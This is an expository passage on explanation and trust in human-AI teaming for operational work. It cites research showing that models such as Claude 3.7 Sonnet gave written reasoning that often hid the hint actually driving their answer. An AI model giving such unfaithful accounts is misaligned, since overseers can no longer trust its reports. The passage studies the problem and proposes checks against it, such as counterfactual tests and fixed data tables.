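A conventional planning tool can show how much weight it gave to fuel and distance by reading those weights from its own calculation. A language model can instead generate an explanation as text, which may sound sensible without describing how the model reached its answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of one of Anthropic's models as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total and another worked out the last digit. The model reached the correct answer, but when asked how, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do, rather than the process it had used.

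The mismatch matters more if it hides a bad reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning was also longer on average, so a detailed account is not necessarily faithful. Both models are now old and the rates for current ones may differ, but engineers can't assume the problem has gone away.

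A written explanation alone should therefore not satisfy a requirement that the system show how it reached its result. A tester can change the factor the explanation mentions and see whether the answer changes. Suppose an agent's explanation for avoiding the bridge road is a possible ambush. If the agent still avoids the road after the tester removes the ambush report, the explanation may have left out another reason. An operator has no time for such tests during a mission and will usually do better to check the sources and the route itself.

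### Fluent language and misplaced trust

Fluent answers can also raise trust without being more accurate. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading them. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more likely to be right. The gap between people's confidence and the models' narrowed when the wording reflected the model's confidence.

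*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This supports Yurrita and colleagues' decision to ask for information that people can check.

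Both studies used question answering rather than operational work, so their results may not fully apply to pilots or planners. A sensible precaution is to keep critical values out of conversational text. An assistant could discuss the choice of airport in ordinary sentences but show runway length, fuel and weather in a fixed table filled directly from the data. The crew could then check the figures without having to judge how convincing the assistant sounds.

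### Should engineers treat a machine as a teammate?

Conversation makes a machine seem more like a colleague, so the old dispute over whether to treat AI as a teammate or a tool matters more. The National Academies committee used the language of teams because people and AI increasingly have separate roles and depend on each other. It assumed that people should be in charge, for both ethical and practical reasons. In its view, research on teams can help designers with communication, training and shared situation awareness. A designer who thinks of the AI only as a tool may design a good screen but forget to decide who takes over when the AI fails.

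The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a leading critic of treating machines as teammates. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers should aim for powerful tools that people control, because computers differ from people and cannot take responsibility for what they do. Calling computers teammates may lead designers to copy human behavior when a better control panel would be more useful, and may lead users to expect judgment or loyalty that the machine does not have.

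Groom and Nass made a related objection in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as team members. Language models weaken part of this argument because they can discuss goals and plans in a way that robots in 2007 could not. But discussing a goal fluently does not show that an agent will keep to it, and people may now accept such agents too readily.

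The experts in Yurrita's workshop took a position between these views. They thought that people and agents could work as a team but that guidelines should account for their unequal relationship. EASA called Level 2 "human-AI teaming" in 2024 and "cooperation or collaboration" by 2026, but in both versions the AI makes decisions under human oversight.

The two sides disagree more about language than design. Both want people to stay in charge and to be able to see and correct what the machine does. The critics' warning matters most for the interface, where a humanlike name, voice or personality could make the machine seem more capable than it is. The committee's case is strongest when engineers analyze the work, because they need to identify every dependency and handoff. They can analyze it as teamwork and still give the operator something that looks and behaves like a tool.
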